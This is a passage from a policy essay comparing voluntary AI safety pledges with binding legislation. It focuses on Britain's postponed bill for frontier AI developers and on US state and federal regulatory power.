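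Rejecting a weak promise doesn't by itself produce a strong law. In the earlier example, a programme worth 35 is a bad choice if a law could have given the public a net gain of 70, but it is better than nothing if no law was available. The Accord may therefore be worth having while Trump opposes binding limits. The danger is that people will still treat it as a substitute when a law becomes possible. As a safeguard, Americans for Responsible Innovation sensibly suggests that states keep their full power to legislate until Congress has enacted and implemented a strong federal framework. Legislators can then accept a voluntary promise without giving up anything in return.

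### Britain's postponed bill

Britain has relied on voluntary arrangements longer than California or New York, and its record looks more like voluntary commitments displacing binding rules. Carnegie Endowment (2023) described the safety commitments that governments and companies made at Bletchley Park in November 2023 as "a major diplomatic breakthrough". The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated a version of this promise that July. Ministers then postponed the bill, and no such law appears to have passed as of early December 2026. Britain has continued to collect voluntary pledges, including the Dumfries House Principles this month.

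The Bletchley commitments probably did not cause the delay to Labour's AI bill, because Labour promised the bill after companies had made them. British newspapers reported in early 2025 that ministers were holding it back to stay in step with the Trump administration. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) relied on companies' goodwill to test models before release. A law could have made this access compulsory, but until one passed, ministers had some reason not to antagonise the companies.

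Britain also has no regional legislature that is likely to impose rules on frontier developers if the British government decides that voluntary pledges are enough for now. In the United States, states such as California and New York could pass their own laws after Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025. A voluntary promise can therefore delay regulation more easily in Britain than in the United States, unless Congress takes away the states' power to make such rules.
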